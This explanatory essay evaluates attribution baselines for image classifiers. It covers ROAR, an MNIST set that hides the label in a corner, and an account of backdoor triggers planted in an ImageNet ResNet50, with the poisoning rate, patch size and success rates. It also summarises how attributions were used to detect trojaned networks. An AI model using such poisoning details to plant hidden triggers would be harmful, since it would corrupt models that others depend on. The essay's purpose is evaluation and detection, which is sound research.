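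*Spectral Integrated Gradients* runs ROAR on CIFAR-10, filling deleted pixels with mean values, but uses it to compare attribution methods. Using it to compare baselines would face an objection that Sturmfels and his co-authors raised. Suppose a model uses only one of two highly correlated features, and the attributions correctly give that feature all the credit. When that feature is deleted, the retrained network can use the other one and remain accurate, so the correct attributions score poorly. This is a serious problem for images, because neighbouring pixels are usually correlated. Baseline Shapley is supposed to describe how one particular model uses its inputs, but ROAR measures what the data contain.

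### A label hidden in the corner

Experimenters can test attributions without filling in removed pixels if they build a model whose behaviour they already know. One example is the network trained on the altered MNIST images described earlier. The top-left corner of each image has an intensity of 255 · y/9, where y is the digit, so it is black for a 0, white for a 9 and grey for the rest. Sturmfels and his co-authors removed the corner from the test images and confirmed that the network relied heavily on it.

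They didn't use these images to compare black with the average colour, but the formula shows which digits would cause problems for each baseline. A black baseline must give the corner of every 0 an attribution of zero. A flat average baseline has an intensity of about 33, so it would have trouble with the digit 1, whose corner has a similar intensity of 28. Half grey would do worst on 4 and 5, whose intensities of 113 and 142 are closest to its own. All three baselines would probably pass a test that used only 9s.

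Tests with a known answer like this can therefore reveal that attributions are blind to a colour, but only if the hidden clue has that colour in some of the images. They can't show how often this matters in ordinary photographs.

### Triggers planted in photographs

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted false associations in an ImageNet classifier. They retrained ResNet50 for two epochs on data in which about one image in 3,000 contained a given small picture and had a false label. Afterwards, a smiley face made the network predict "bullfrog" for almost any photograph, and a green star on a wallet made it predict "orangutan". The four planted patches worked 92% to 98% of the time. Each was 64 × 64 pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph, with blurred edges so that the network couldn't learn to look for a sharp border.

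Casper and colleagues ran 16 attribution methods from the Captum library on images that contained a trigger, and measured how well each method's maps correlated with the trigger's position. Most methods barely beat a simple edge detector, if at all, even though the edge detector ignores the network.

An earlier version of the evaluation scored each map by its average absolute difference from the trigger's footprint, and included a blank map that assigns zero to every pixel. All of the 16 methods except the occlusion method of Zeiler and Fergus did worse than the blank map almost all the time. Machine learning papers often call trivial competitors like the blank map and the edge detector "baselines", but in Shapley value attribution a baseline is a stand-in for absent pixels.

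Having a higher error than a blank map is a less serious failure than it sounds. The trigger covers about 8% of the photograph, so if its footprint counts as 1 and the rest as 0, a blank map has an average error of about 0.08. A map that marks the trigger perfectly but has faint scores averaging 0.1 elsewhere has an error of 0.09, although anyone looking at it would find the trigger at once. Still, a blank map is easy to beat, since marking one trigger pixel correctly and leaving the rest blank is enough. Failing to beat an edge detector is a more serious problem.

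Correct attributions sometimes extend beyond the footprint. The green star changes the prediction only when it is on a wallet, so the network must also use the wallet, and the wallet should get some credit.

The benchmark used the methods off the shelf and didn't vary their baselines, so its results don't show whether the average colour is better than black. Running the same method with several baselines could test this, but the results would depend on the choice of triggers. The smiley, clownfish, green star and strawberry are colourful, and an average-colour baseline should work well for all of them. A fair test would also need grey, black and white triggers.

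Planted triggers also allow a more practical test of whether attributions help tell altered networks from clean ones. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes work on 288 classifiers of street signs, half of which had a trigger. A team at Boston University looked for unusual attribution maps, some from integrated gradients, and according to the report, the choice of baseline significantly affects the results. On networks that detect malicious PDF files, the method ranked an altered network above a clean one up to 99% of the time. The method may not work for locating or outlining objects in images, because triggers there seldom leave a clear trace in the attributions.
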